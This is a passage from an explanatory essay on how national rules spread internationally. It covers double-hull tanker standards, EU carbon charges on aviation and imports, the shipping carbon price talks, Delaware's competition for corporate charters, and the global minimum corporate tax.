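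The US Coast Guard, which represents the country at the IMO, saw that the American rules would affect shipping worldwide and sought an international standard. In November 1990, three months after the act became law, the United States proposed one to the IMO's environment committee, according to the Coast Guard's *Double Hull Standards for Vessels Carrying Oil in Bulk* (1995). The committee approved a draft for circulation in July 1991 and adopted the final text on 6 March 1992.

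The text amended MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, and took effect in July 1993. New tankers of 5,000 tonnes deadweight or more (deadweight measures how much a ship can carry) needed a double hull or an approved equivalent if owners ordered them from 6 July 1993 or took delivery from 6 July 1996. Owners of larger existing tankers had to convert or retire them 25 or 30 years after delivery. Under American law alone, owners could still use old tankers elsewhere, but the treaty ended their use in international trade.

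There is good evidence that the American decision made the IMO act sooner. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2000)142-4* (2000) states that the IMO "had to take action" because the United States had acted alone. The Commission was arguing for strict European rules at the time, so it had a motive to emphasize the effect of acting alone. But the National Research Council gives a similar account, and the dates support it. Neither source records what persuaded individual governments, many of which had their own reasons to fear oil spills.

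The United States itself did not accept the amendments. The amendments allowed alternatives to the double hull, such as the mid-deck tanker, which limits leaks by dividing the cargo tanks horizontally, and set a different timetable for retiring old ships. In December 1992 the American government declared that the amendments would not bind it without its express approval, and made a similar declaration about the next round in 2002. Its own law continued to govern tankers in American waters.

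### Europe speeds up the phase-out

MARPOL allowed some single-hull tankers to operate until 2026, but all of them would have to leave American waters by 2015. A study for the European Commission estimated that, between 2000 and 2025, an average of 15 per cent of crude oil tankers would be banned from American waters but still legal under the treaty. The Commission feared that these ships would come to Europe, where old ships were already a concern. Of the 77 tankers lost worldwide between January 1992 and March 1999, 60 were more than 20 years old.

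In March 2000, three months after the tanker Erika broke up off Brittany, the European Commission proposed to align Europe's phase-out of single-hull tankers with the American one. Most member states wanted the tankers retired faster but preferred an international rule to a European one, as Agence Europe's *Council welcomes, in principal, Commission Communication* (2000) reports. The Commission agreed to seek a rule through the IMO first. Europe could still act on its own if that failed, according to Marine Link's *INTERTANKO Calls For "Reasoned Solution" In Wake Of Single Hull Phase Out*.

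At the end of 2000, European transport ministers threatened to ban single-hull tankers unilaterally unless the IMO acted, according to *EU Passes Ban On Single Hull Tankers* (2001), a Reuters report in Marine Link. Many people in shipping saw the negotiations as a test of whether the IMO could remain the industry's only international regulator. In April 2001 its members agreed on a faster timetable. The evidence here is stronger than for 1992, because the threat was public and specific, and the agreement followed within months.

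The European Union wrote the IMO's timetable into its own law in February 2002, after accepting weaker limits to reach agreement. The Commission had wanted to ban the oldest large tankers by 2005 and other large ones by 2010, but the agreed dates were 2007 and 2015. It had also wanted to cover ships from 600 tonnes deadweight, but the final law started at 5,000. A later law, *Regulation (EC) No 1726/2003* (2003), describes the negotiated limits as "less stringent on all accounts".

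Another old tanker, the Prestige, sank off Spain in November 2002. This time the Union legislated before the IMO had agreed. In July 2003 it passed a regulation that restored the 2005 and 2010 deadlines and banned single-hull tankers from carrying heavy oil to or from its ports. The ban took effect for most tankers on 21 October. The regulation also required the Commission and member states to seek similar rules worldwide before the end of the year.

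According to Marine Link's *EU Single-Hull Phase-Out Elicits IMO Scorn* (2003), William O'Neil, the head of the IMO, objected that a global industry needed global standards. He was especially disappointed because the IMO had already agreed to hold a special meeting in December on the European proposals. At that meeting, IMO members adopted the 2005 and 2010 deadlines and a worldwide ban on carrying heavy oil in single-hull tankers. FreightWaves' *European Commission welcomes IMO tanker decision* reports that Loyola de Palacio, the European commissioner for transport, welcomed the global application of Europe's proposals.

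The table gives the main deadlines for retiring single-hull tankers. "Oldest designs" are large tankers without separate ballast tanks placed to shield the cargo.

| Adopted | Rule | Main deadlines for single-hull tankers | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1990 | American law | 2010, or 2015 with a double bottom or double sides | Retirements from 1995 |
| March 1992 | MARPOL | 25 or 30 years after delivery, so 2026 at the latest | July 1993 |
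| April 2001 | MARPOL | 2007 for the oldest designs, 2015 for others | September 2002 |
| February 2002 | European law | The same dates, with no extensions after 2015 | September 2002 |
| July 2003 | European law | 2005 for the oldest designs, 2010 for most others | October 2003 |
| December 2003 | MARPOL | 2005 for the oldest designs, 2010 for most others | April 2005 |

The treaty allowed flag states to keep some ships in service beyond these dates. That could have revived competition between lenient registries, but the amendments also let other members refuse such ships entry to their ports. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 417/2002* (2002) used this right to close European ports to them after 2015, so owners who obtained extensions had fewer places to trade.

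### Inspections in port

A port also has to check whether visiting ships meet the rules, a practice called port-state control. In 1982 a group of European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, which set common procedures for inspecting foreign ships. Each country aimed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that visited its ports each year, and the authorities shared the results. Inspectors can detain a ship that fails.

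Inspections work better when neighbouring countries act together. If only one country were strict, ships could unload in a neighbouring one, and ports might compete to be lenient, as registries had. The European Commission warned against such "ports of convenience". Shared records also help inspectors single out ships that have failed inspections elsewhere.

Latin American authorities signed a similar agreement in 1992, with a target of 15 per cent, and Asian and Pacific authorities followed in 1993, aiming for 25 per cent across their region by 2000. Inspectors in Europe, the Americas and Australia made more than 40,000 inspections in 1994, according to an interim report from the National Academies. In 1995 the European Union made the Paris procedures compulsory for its members. After the Erika disaster, the Commission proposed banning ships more than 15 years old that inspectors had detained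 more than twice in two years.

The Erika's sinking also showed the limits of inspection. Its certificates were in order, it had passed a major survey the year before, and port inspectors had found no deficiencies that May. Inspectors usually board while a ship is loading or unloading, when they can see little of its tanks and almost nothing of its underwater structure. The European Commission added that member states were carrying out fewer inspections than the law required.

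### Whether open registries raised their standards

In *Flagging Standards* (2006), Elizabeth DeSombre examined how competition between registries affected safety, environmental and labour rules. She found that low standards lose much of their economic advantage when governments, international organisations and private groups together exclude substandard ships. This put pressure on open registries to raise their standards, while traditional maritime countries lowered theirs somewhat when they set up additional registries for international shipping. DeSombre called the outcome a "race to the middle" in the subtitle of a 2008 article, *Globalization, competition, and convergence*.

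Her findings only partly support the fear of a race to the bottom or the hope of a race to the top. Port rules raised the lowest standards, but countries still competed for ships. A registry can accept stricter safety rules and still offer the low taxes and access to cheaper crews that attract many owners. This may help explain why open registries, which now account for more than 70 per cent of the world's shipping capacity, have kept their customers.

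### Why tankers were a favourable case

A double hull is a feature of the ship itself, so officials can check for it in the ship's plans and certificates, and the owner cannot remove it between voyages. Corrosion is much harder to check, as the Erika showed. But a ship can meet a simple, visible requirement and still be badly designed. The National Research Council found that more than half of double-hull tankers under 160,000 tonnes deadweight had cargo tanks stretching the full width of the ship. It calculated that, in an accident, such ships would spill about twice as much oil on average as double-hull tankers with divided tanks.

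The ships also serve many ports. In 1998 the European Union and the United States together took about half of the world's crude oil imports, so an owner shut out of both would have lost much of the market. Once both had adopted strict rules, it made less sense to build or keep a separate fleet for other countries. Double-hull ships rose from 4 per cent of the world tanker fleet in 1990 to 10 per cent in 1994, and to about 21 per cent of tankers by January 2000. It is not possible to tell from these figures how much of the rise was voluntary and how much was due to the treaty, which covered most new orders from July 1993.

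Compliance cost oil buyers little. The National Research Council estimated the extra cost of replacing the world's single-hull tankers with double-hull ones, and running them for 20 years, at about $30 billion. This was roughly 10 cents per barrel of oil, or at most 1 per cent of the delivered price. Under a common rule, owners could try to pass this cost on without being undercut by rivals with cheaper ships.

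Finally, governments did not need a new institution or treaty, because the IMO already had a technical committee, regular meetings and a convention it could amend. Having these does not guarantee agreement, and the IMO has struggled to agree on a carbon price for shipping. But after the committee adopts an amendment to MARPOL, the change binds each member automatically unless that government objects in time, as the United States did in 1992 and 2002. Other governments therefore could not hold up the double-hull rules simply by failing to ratify them.

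## Carbon charges on flights and imports: when other states push back

Oil tankers came under a strict worldwide rule within two years of the first national law. The European Union hoped for a similar result when it decided to charge airlines for the carbon dioxide emitted on flights to and from Europe. The United States, China and India resisted, and the Union suspended the charge on most international flights. Governments later agreed on a worldwide scheme that costs airlines far less.

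### Charging for the whole flight

The European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, caps the total emissions of the industries it covers. A company must hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. It can buy allowances from other companies, but the Union issues fewer each year, so total emissions have to fall.

In 2008 the Union decided to include aviation in its emissions trading system. From 2012, airlines would need allowances for the whole of every flight landing in or leaving the European Economic Area (the Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). An American airline flying from San Francisco to Frankfurt would need allowances even for the fuel it burned over Nevada and the Atlantic, so critics objected that the Union was regulating conduct abroad.

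The charge gave airlines no reason to change what they did on other routes. A tanker keeps its double hull wherever it sails, but an airline can pay for carbon on its Frankfurt flights and not on its Tokyo flights, and treating the two markets differently costs it almost nothing. The charge could therefore spread only if other governments adopted something like it.

The American airlines' trade association and several airlines challenged the rules in an English court, which referred the case to the Union's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, they argued that the rules broke the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, the Kyoto climate protocol and a 2007 air transport agreement between Europe and the United States. The court's adviser, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, disagreed. According to the court's summary,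 she considered taking off or landing at a European airport an "adequate territorial link" to the whole flight. The court upheld the rules in December 2011, in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2011).

### Threats against airlines and aircraft makers

The ruling did not persuade other governments. China and India told their airlines not to comply. According to the American Action Forum's *U.S.-EU Aviation Carbon-price Battle Ahead?* (2026), China also threatened to cancel orders for Airbus aircraft. This threat gave Airbus, a large European exporter, a reason to oppose a climate rule that did not apply to it.

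Congress responded with the *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme Prohibition Act of 2011* (2012). It directed the transport secretary to forbid American airlines from taking part in the European system if he found a ban was in the public interest. President Obama signed it on 27 November 2012. By then the Union had announced a one-year postponement for international flights, so the signed law cannot explain that decision, although the bill had been before Congress for months.

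Bradford's theory assumes that a foreign company is free to comply, and a ban of this kind takes that freedom away. If the secretary had used his power, American airlines would have had to break European law, break American law or stop flying to Europe.

In 2013 the Union "stopped the clock" by limiting the system to flights within Europe, on condition that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, develop a worldwide solution. In 2016 ICAO's members agreed on the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA).

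### How CORSIA compares with the European system

CORSIA requires airlines to buy credits only for emissions above a baseline, and it does not cap emissions. The credits come from projects that are supposed to reduce emissions elsewhere, often in developing countries. The baseline was originally set at 2020 emissions. When the pandemic grounded most aircraft that year, ICAO changed it to 85 per cent of the 2019 level (Brazzola, 2026, *EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy*).

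If emissions under the scheme are back at their 2019 level, airlines must offset 15 of every 100 tonnes. Under the European system they must buy allowances for all 100, because free allowances for airlines ended in 2026. The table uses Brazzola's price ranges and an exchange rate of $1.12 to the euro.

| For every 100 tonnes emitted | European system | CORSIA |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes the airline pays for | 100 | 15 |
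| Price per tonne | €66–93 (about $74–104) | $10–22 |
| Total cost | About $7,400–10,400 | $150–330 |

The European system costs at least 22 times as much. If emissions rose to 20 per cent above their 2019 level, airlines would have to offset 29 of every 100 tonnes, and the European system would still cost at least 11 times as much. Brazzola adds that credits always cost an airline less than the extra cost of cleaner fuel, and that the quality of many credits is disputed.

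CORSIA's advantage is its breadth. By January 2026, 130 countries were taking part, including the United States. But it covers only about 60 per cent of emissions from international aviation, because participation is voluntary until 2027 and flights to or from China, India, Brazil and Russia do not yet count.

The international minimum rose, since no worldwide agreement had previously required airlines to pay for their emissions. But Europe gave up a great deal in return. Its system now covers about 64 million tonnes of aviation emissions a year and would cover about 80 million more if it included all departing flights. CORSIA has been a weak substitute for those flights.

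Airlines also use the agreement to argue against stricter rules. They used to describe CORSIA as inadequate, Brazzola writes, but their associations now want to strengthen it as the "global solution", evidently to keep international flights out of the European system. EasyJet and Ryanair once supported a wider European system, which would have put more of the burden on long-haul rivals. Both have changed their position, and Ryanair now wants flights within Europe removed from the system too.

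### A second attempt, with a smaller radius

European law required the Commission to review CORSIA in 2026. Euronews (2026) reported that the Union was likely to extend its own emissions trading system if CORSIA fell short of the Paris climate agreement's goals or covered less than 70 per cent of international aviation emissions. In July the Commission found that CORSIA had "not been sufficiently strengthened yet" (European Commission, *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review*, 2026).

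It nevertheless proposed only a partial extension. From 2029, the system would cover flights leaving Europe for airports within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt. Airlines could deduct what they had paid under CORSIA. Flights arriving in Europe would stay exempt, except those by business jets. The proposal still needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

The radius includes Istanbul, Dubai and Doha but no airport in the United States or China. *What the 2026 ETS review means for transport*, by the European campaign group T&E, says this reduces the risk of retaliation. The group estimates the system would cover about 59 per cent of emissions from flights leaving European airports, compared with about 44 per cent now on Brazzola's figures.

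Including nearby hubs would also address airlines' complaint that passengers can avoid the European charge by changing planes in Istanbul or Dubai. However, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that even if the system covered all departing flights at €70 a tonne, the emissions that escaped this way would equal only about 1.2 per cent of those on the newly covered routes. In Bradford's terms, most passengers are inelastic, so foreign governments are a much greater obstacle for the Union than passengers who reroute.

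Even the smaller plan has met opposition. Within hours, ICAO complained that the plan "would undermine the only globally harmonized measure" on carbon dioxide from international flights (Lecca, 2026, *UN rejects EU carbon pricing for flights to Middle East*). In November Saudi Arabia, with support from Kuwait, Qatar and Egypt, urged ICAO's members to back a global approach. It wants CORSIA to be the only emissions scheme for international flights, according to *European emissions proposal faces Middle East pushback at UN aviation agency* (Lampert, 2026).

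### A carbon charge on imports

The Union has had more success with goods. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism has been in full operation since 1 January 2026. It puts an emissions fee on imports of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). European producers already pay for their emissions through the trading system. Without the fee, they could lose sales to foreign producers that pay nothing, and emissions would move abroad instead of falling, a problem known as carbon leakage.

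The border charge gets round Scharpf's problem, that clean and dirty steel look the same, by making the importer report how much carbon dioxide the producer emitted. Without verified figures, the importer must use default values set by the Commission.

Suppose making a tonne of ordinary steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, making a tonne of cleaner steel emits 0.5 tonnes, and an allowance for one tonne of carbon dioxide costs €80. Once the charge applies in full, an importer would owe €160 per tonne of ordinary steel and €40 per tonne of cleaner steel, minus any carbon price the producer has actually paid at home.

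| One tonne of steel | Carbon price paid at home | Charge at the European border | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steel, no carbon price at home | €0 | €160 | €160 |
| Ordinary steel, €15 on every tonne of emissions | €30 | €130 | €160 |
| Ordinary steel, €15 but free allowances for 80 per cent of emissions | €6 | €154 | €160 |
| Cleaner steel, no carbon price at home | €0 | €40 | €40 |

For now, importers pay less than the full charge because European steelmakers still receive some free allowances, and the EU reduces the border charge to match. If free allowances covered 1.3 of the 2 tonnes, for example, the importer would pay for the other 0.7 tonnes, or €56. In July, the Commission proposed extending the phase-out of the free allowances to 2038, which would also delay the full charge on imports.

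The deduction gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon. In the second row of the table, the producer's government collects €30 that would otherwise go to Europe. But the producer has less reason to ask for such a law. If it sells one tonne in ten to Europe, a domestic carbon price of €15 costs it €300 on every ten tonnes of steel and saves it €30 at the border. Unlike Vogel's German carmakers, this steelmaker would pay more on everything it sold outside Europe.

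A company could also sell cleaner steel to Europe and dirtier steel elsewhere. If it has one clean plant and one dirty plant, it can do this without cutting its emissions.

In November 2026 the Commission set rules for deducting carbon costs paid abroad from the charge, and it recognised schemes in Turkey, China, India, South Korea, Britain and several other countries (Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). The list is weak evidence that the charge caused these schemes. South Korea's dates from 2015, and China opened its national market in 2021, the year the Commission first proposed the charge. Turkey and India acted later, so the charge is more likely to have influenced them, but both also have their own climate targets. The rules do affect how a scheme should work. To qualify for the deduction, it must bind producers, apply to exports as well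 as domestic sales, and collect real money, since free allowances and refunds reduce the deduction.

Britain has gone furthest to avoid the charge, by agreeing to link its carbon market with the Union's. It is also introducing its own border charge, a clear case of de jure spread. It plans to exempt European goods from January 2027, a year before British steel exporters get the same treatment from the Union. UK Steel, the industry's association, wants the government to reverse the early exemption (Haas, 2026, *UK Steel urges government to reverse early CBAM exemption for EU steel*). The United States has won a smaller concession. After the American government raised concerns about smaller American companies, the Commission promised in a joint trade statement of August 2025 to work on more flexibility.

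On 1 December 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to strengthen the charge by extending it to 417 more goods containing a lot of steel or aluminium from 2028. European manufacturers had complained that they paid more for steel while rivals could import finished parts free of the charge. The deal also allows temporary exemptions, for instance if prices in Europe rise for a sustained period (Silva 2026, *EU reaches long-awaited deal on CBAM extension to downstream goods*). The Finnish steelmaker Outokumpu welcomed the deal but had wanted the extension a year earlier. This is Vogel's second route, in which producers inside a strict market favour rules that also burden their foreign rivals.

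The border charge is harder for other governments to obstruct than the charge on flights. Congress could threaten to forbid American airlines from buying allowances, but the importer, usually a company in Europe, pays the border charge. Foreign governments can still retaliate with tariffs or bargain for exemptions.

### The shipping carbon price

Ships produce about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 the members of the IMO set a target of net-zero emissions by around 2050, and in April 2025 they approved a draft Net-Zero Framework to meet it. Ships would have had to reduce the emissions from each unit of fuel energy in line with two sets of targets, one stricter than the other. Owners of ships that missed them would have bought "remedial units", and the money would have gone into a fund to help developing countries make shipping cleaner.

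The framework needed a further vote in October 2025. Before the vote, the American government said it was considering port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions on officials from countries that supported the framework. It has threatened similar measures over European digital rules. Members postponed the decision for a year.

Governments met again in London in the first week of December 2026 and did not put the framework to a vote. Most backed it, including the European Union, China, Brazil and the small island states, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition. The United States instead proposed a voluntary reward scheme that would also count liquefied natural gas as an eligible alternative fuel, MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon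 Price* (2026) reports.

Members approved an outline for a weaker text. It starts with one set of targets instead of two and doesn't yet specify their level. It would also let companies that miss the targets invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief points out that a company could earn a return on such an investment, and so profit from missing its target. Negotiations resume in April 2027, and ships would not have to comply before 2030.

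Arsenio Dominguez, the head of the IMO, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that sacrificing unity to force a decision could make it harder to write guidelines and set up certification later (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Tonga replied, in effect, that the compromise only postponed the main disputes to the next session.

The contrast with the tanker rules supports Drezner's view that effective international standards need agreement among the great powers. The United States had wanted other countries to require double hulls, but it opposed the carbon price, and support from the European Union and China was not enough. Costs and benefits may matter too. Double hulls added little to the price of oil, and each country that required them protected its own coast. A carbon price could reduce demand for oil, and its benefits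 are spread across the world.

### Coercion or the only lever

Opponents see these measures as coercion. In *The "European Emissions Trading Scheme Prohibition Act"*, leaders of the House transportation committee called the aviation charge an "unfair" scheme to tax American and other nations' airlines. Their complaint has some merit, since foreign citizens had no vote on the charge, it covered fuel burned far from Europe, and the revenue stayed in Europe. The charge also provoked threats against an unrelated industry. The 2026 proposal suggests that retaliation works, since it would charge for flights to Dubai but not to New York, even though the New York flight is longer and emits more.

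Supporters reply that nothing else had worked. Annie Petsonk of the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, called the European system "the one lever that actually moved ICAO" after 15 years of inaction, in the group's *Disappointing, short-sighted Senate bill could jeopardize international action on aviation pollution*. The timing fits her account, since ICAO's members agreed on CORSIA three years after the Union suspended its charge on condition that they act. But the timing does not show what would have happened if the Union had held firm or never acted.

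Shipping suggests that both sides are partly right. The EU has applied its emissions trading system to ships calling at its ports since 2024, and has proposed a review to avoid double payment if the IMO agrees on a carbon price. That gave shipowners a reason to prefer a single worldwide charge. Governments approved a draft, but American threats stopped them from adopting it. European pressure may help start negotiations, but it has not been strong enough to secure a demanding agreement against American opposition.

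The dispute over flights may return in 2032, when the Commission plans to assess CORSIA again. If the scheme is working well, the Union would limit its own system to flights within Europe and to a few neighbouring countries. If not, the Commission may propose covering all departing flights, including those to the United States. The American Action Forum estimates that this would cost at least €9 billion a year on transatlantic routes, assuming a carbon price of €140 a tonne. It expects the US transport secretary to use the 2012 law in response to forbid American airlines from complying.

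## Company charters, corporate tax and labour rules: where competition lowers standards

The European Union could charge airlines for carbon because most travellers to Europe could not easily avoid its airports. A government has much less power over things a company can move without losing customers, such as its legal home or the country where it reports its profits. Competition between governments has loosened rules most clearly in these two areas. The evidence that it has loosened labour rules is mixed, and the evidence for environmental rules is weak.

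### The charge against Delaware

The Delaware effect is named after the competition for company charters. The state that charters an American company sets the rules between its managers and shareholders, and collects an annual franchise tax in return. *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano, 2014) reports that these payments averaged 17 per cent of Delaware's tax revenue from 1966 to 2000. By 2025 the company franchise brought in about $2.2 billion, more than a third of the state's budget, according to WHYY's *Delaware Gov. Meyer signs corporate law overhaul legislation*.

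In 1933 Louis Brandeis, a justice of the US Supreme Court, described the states' competition for company charters as a race "not of diligence but of laxity". William Cary, a law professor at Columbia, made the best-known version of this complaint in 1974. He argued that managers decide where to incorporate, so a state that wants incorporation fees has to please them, and that Delaware's courts had done so at the expense of shareholders. He called this a "race for the bottom" and proposed federal minimum standards.

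Ralph Winter, a law professor who later became a judge, replied in 1977 that Cary had overlooked investors. If the law lets managers take advantage of shareholders, investors will pay less for the shares. The company then finds it harder to raise money and falls behind its competitors. Its low share price also attracts buyers, who may take it over and dismiss the managers. Managers who want to keep their jobs therefore have a reason to choose the law investors prefer. Swire points out that Cary and Winter agreed that competition had made company law more lenient. They disagreed about whether this left shareholders worse off.

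Romano, a law professor at Yale, supports Winter with evidence from event studies, which compare a company's share price after an announcement with the price a statistical model would have predicted without it. Eight such studies examined companies that announced a move to another state, usually Delaware. All eight found gains, averaging 1.28 per cent, and the gains were statistically significant in five.

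Critics of state competition reply that a package of laws can benefit shareholders overall and still contain harmful parts. Romano answers that investors care about the package. But the studies she relies on compare one state's law with another's when both states are free to compete, so they cannot show how shareholders would have fared under the federal minimum that Cary wanted.

Romano accepts that competition has worked badly for laws on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Managers who expect to lose their jobs have little reason to care what investors think of them. Many states passed laws that made such takeovers harder, often because a local company had become a target and asked for help. More than 20 other states acted before Delaware, and Delaware's law was milder. Romano explains that Delaware charters so many companies, buyers as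 well as targets, that no single target has much influence over the legislature.

Pennsylvania's law was among the harshest, and share prices of companies chartered there fell. Investors pressed the companies to opt out, which the law allowed, and most of the publicly traded ones did. Hardly any other state copied the law. Investors restrained the competition in this case, as Winter predicted, but only because the law was optional.

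Congress is another restraint. Roe (2005), in *Delaware's Politics*, points out that Washington could take over company law whenever it chose, as it partly did with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Managers and investors prefer to settle their differences in Delaware, because Congress would also listen to groups with other aims. Delaware therefore has a reason not to give managers everything they ask for, since investors who lost badly might turn to Washington. *The Race to the Middle* (2025) argues more broadly that states often settle on mainstream rules, partly because companies know them and partly because they reduce the risk of federal intervention. On this view, the possibility of a federal minimum can limit how far standards fall.

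### Delaware changes its law to keep companies

In January 2024 a Delaware court struck down a $56 billion pay package that Tesla had awarded to its chief executive, Elon Musk. The state's Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025, but by then Musk had moved Tesla's charter to Texas. Early in 2025 Meta, Dropbox and the investment firm Pershing Square openly discussed leaving too. Delaware's governor and legislators soon began drafting Senate Bill 21, which passed the state Senate unopposed and the House by 32 votes to 7. The governor signed it on 25 March 2025. Krista Griffith, one of its sponsors, told the House: "Our goal is to have companies stay here, not leave here."

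The law mainly concerns controlling shareholders, such as founders with enough votes to dominate their companies. Suppose a founder wants a public company he controls to buy a private business he owns. If the company overpays, he gains and the other shareholders lose. Previously, such a deal escaped strict review in court only if a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders both approved it. Under the new law, one of these approvals is enough for most deals. The law also narrows shareholders' right to inspect internal documents that they often need before they can sue.

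Two studies disagree about how share prices responded to the bill. Khoo and Tallarita (2025), in *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform*, compared the 1,000 largest companies chartered in Delaware with the 1,000 largest American companies chartered elsewhere. After legislators announced the bill, the Delaware companies' shares did 1.4 per cent worse, a loss of about $700 billion. Shares in Delaware companies with two classes of shares, which usually give founders extra votes, did 2.3 per cent worse than those of other Delaware companies. Another version of the paper found that active mutual funds also reduced their holdings of Delaware companies relative to passive funds.

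Aaron Dolgoff and Tiago Duarte-Silva of the consulting firm CRA found that SB21, a bill changing Delaware corporate law, had no discernible effect on shareholder returns (CRA, 2025). They compared the average returns of Delaware companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with those of the other companies in the index, from the bill's introduction to its signing. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (2025) notes that they did not examine whether some companies gained or lost more than others. An average could hide a loss confined to companies with powerful founders, and much else moved share prices during those five weeks.

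Khoo and Tallarita's total of $700 billion may also include losses caused by other news in the same days, because it is very large for a law that changes little at companies without a controlling shareholder. Their comparison among Delaware companies is more informative because the losses were largest where the law matters most. But many companies with two classes of shares are in technology, and their share prices can move together for reasons unrelated to the law.

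If investors did dislike the law, that did not prevent it. Winter's argument relies on takeovers to discipline managers, but nobody can take over a company whose founder holds most of the votes and refuses to sell. Such a founder can also approve reincorporating in another state with his own votes. Jetley and Mulford (2025), in *DExit*, found that 16 public companies worth more than $250 million left Delaware between January 2024 and June 2025. In ten of them, the largest owner held at least a third of the votes. Investors' restraint on managers is therefore weakest at the companies most likely to leave, but it does not vanish. Investors who expect a controlling shareholder to take value for himself demand a higher return (*What Europe Can Learn from the Law Economics of Delaware SB 21*, 2026), which makes it more expensive for his company to raise money.

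Bryan Townsend, the bill's main sponsor, expected it to "dramatically stem the tide" of departures (Spotlight Delaware, 2025). At least one company, the online retailer MercadoLibre, dropped its plan to move to Texas. But shareholders of public companies were still asked to vote on 26 proposals to leave Delaware in 2025, according to *DExit One Year Later* by Foley & Lardner, a law firm whose partners worked on a competing Texas law. Dell's shareholders approved a move to Texas in June 2026 (Law360, *Dell Shareholders Approve Legal Move To Texas*). Delaware's share of companies going public fell to 61.8 per cent in 2025, from a historical average near 87 per cent (Legal Theory Blog, *Edwards & Chatman on DExit for Dollars*, 2026).

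Private companies moved the other way. Verstein's *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census* reports that about 30 per cent more corporations formed in Delaware in 2025 than in 2024, while the number formed in the rest of the country stayed flat. Private companies supply about two thirds of the state's revenue from charters. However, the increase began before legislators announced the bill, so it is weak evidence that the bill attracted them.

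Other states have joined the competition for company charters. Texas passed a law in 2025 that protects directors' good-faith decisions from challenge and lets companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake before they can sue on the company's behalf. Nevada also revised its law and has attracted more of the public companies leaving Delaware than Texas has. This is a race to the bottom, though it is less certain whether shareholders are worse off.

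The federal government has not acted as the restraint that Roe described, either. Paul Atkins, the head of the federal stock market regulator, has criticised Delaware for doing too little to curb shareholder lawsuits. The possibility of federal intervention protects shareholders only if federal officials want stricter rules than the states do.

### Competition over corporate tax

Governments have also been cutting the tax on company profits for more than 40 years. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, puts the average statutory rate (the rate written into law) at about 40 per cent worldwide in 1980 and 23.5 per cent in 2024. A lower rate may persuade a company to build a factory in a country, or to report more of its profit there without moving any workers or machines. A multinational can do the latter by having a subsidiary in a low-tax country own its patents and charge the other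 subsidiaries for using them.

Falling corporate tax rates alone do not show that countries were competing, because governments may have cut them for similar domestic reasons. Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano tested for competition in *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?* (2008). They studied 21 rich countries from 1982 to 1999 and estimated how each country's rate responded to a weighted average of the others'. When that average fell by 1 percentage point, a country tended to cut its own rate by about 0.7 points.

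When countries respond this strongly to each other's tax cuts, modest cuts can become large ones. Suppose every country wants to cut its tax rate by 3 percentage points for its own reasons, and also cuts by 0.7 points for every point of the average cut elsewhere. If each country's final cut is x points, then x = 3 + 0.7x, so x is 10. Competition accounts for 7 of those 10 points.

Devereux and his co-authors found the strongest responses in statutory rates and in the average tax on a whole investment, which matter most to a multinational choosing where to report profits or put a plant. The response was weaker for the tax on a small addition to an existing investment. Responses appeared mainly among countries that had lifted most of their controls on moving capital abroad. These patterns are what competition would produce. If governments had only been imitating a fashionable policy, whether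 capital could leave should have mattered less.

Corporate tax receipts in rich countries have not fallen as a share of national income since the 1980s, even though tax rates have. This is partly because many governments removed deductions when they cut rates, and partly because company profits grew. Without the competition to cut rates, governments might have collected more, or relied less on taxes on wages and spending.

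### A minimum tax that other countries can collect

In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, led the negotiations. A low-tax country would otherwise gain by staying out, so the agreement lets other countries collect whatever tax that country declines to collect.

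A company works out the tax rate it actually pays in each country. If the rate is below 15 per cent, the company owes a "top-up tax" for the difference. The country where it earned the profit has the first claim to this tax. If that country does not collect it, the parent company's country can. If the parent company's country has not adopted the rules either, other countries where the group operates can divide the tax according to how many workers and how much property the group has in each.

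Suppose a German group's subsidiary earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. Leaving aside some deductions, the rules produce these results:

| What governments do | Tax in the low-tax country | Tax elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country applies a minimum tax | €5 million | €0 | €5 million |
| The low-tax country adopts its own top-up tax | €15 million | €0 | €15 million |
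| It does not, so Germany collects the top-up | €5 million | €10 million | €15 million |
| Neither collects it, so other countries do | €5 million | €10 million | €15 million |

Once enough other countries apply the rules, the low-tax country cannot save the group any money by declining to tax it, because other governments will collect the €10 million instead. Its best response is to collect the money itself, even if it never wanted a minimum tax. European port rules had a similar effect on ship registries, by reducing what an owner could gain from registering a ship in a lenient country.

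The first results fit this reasoning. The European Union, Britain, Japan and others began applying the rules in 2024. Ireland and Bermuda raised their rates because other governments could now collect the tax they left uncollected. Ireland, which had built much of its economic policy on a 12.5 per cent rate, introduced a top-up to 15 per cent for large groups in 2024. Bermuda, long a tax haven, introduced a 15 per cent corporate income tax for large multinationals from 2025.

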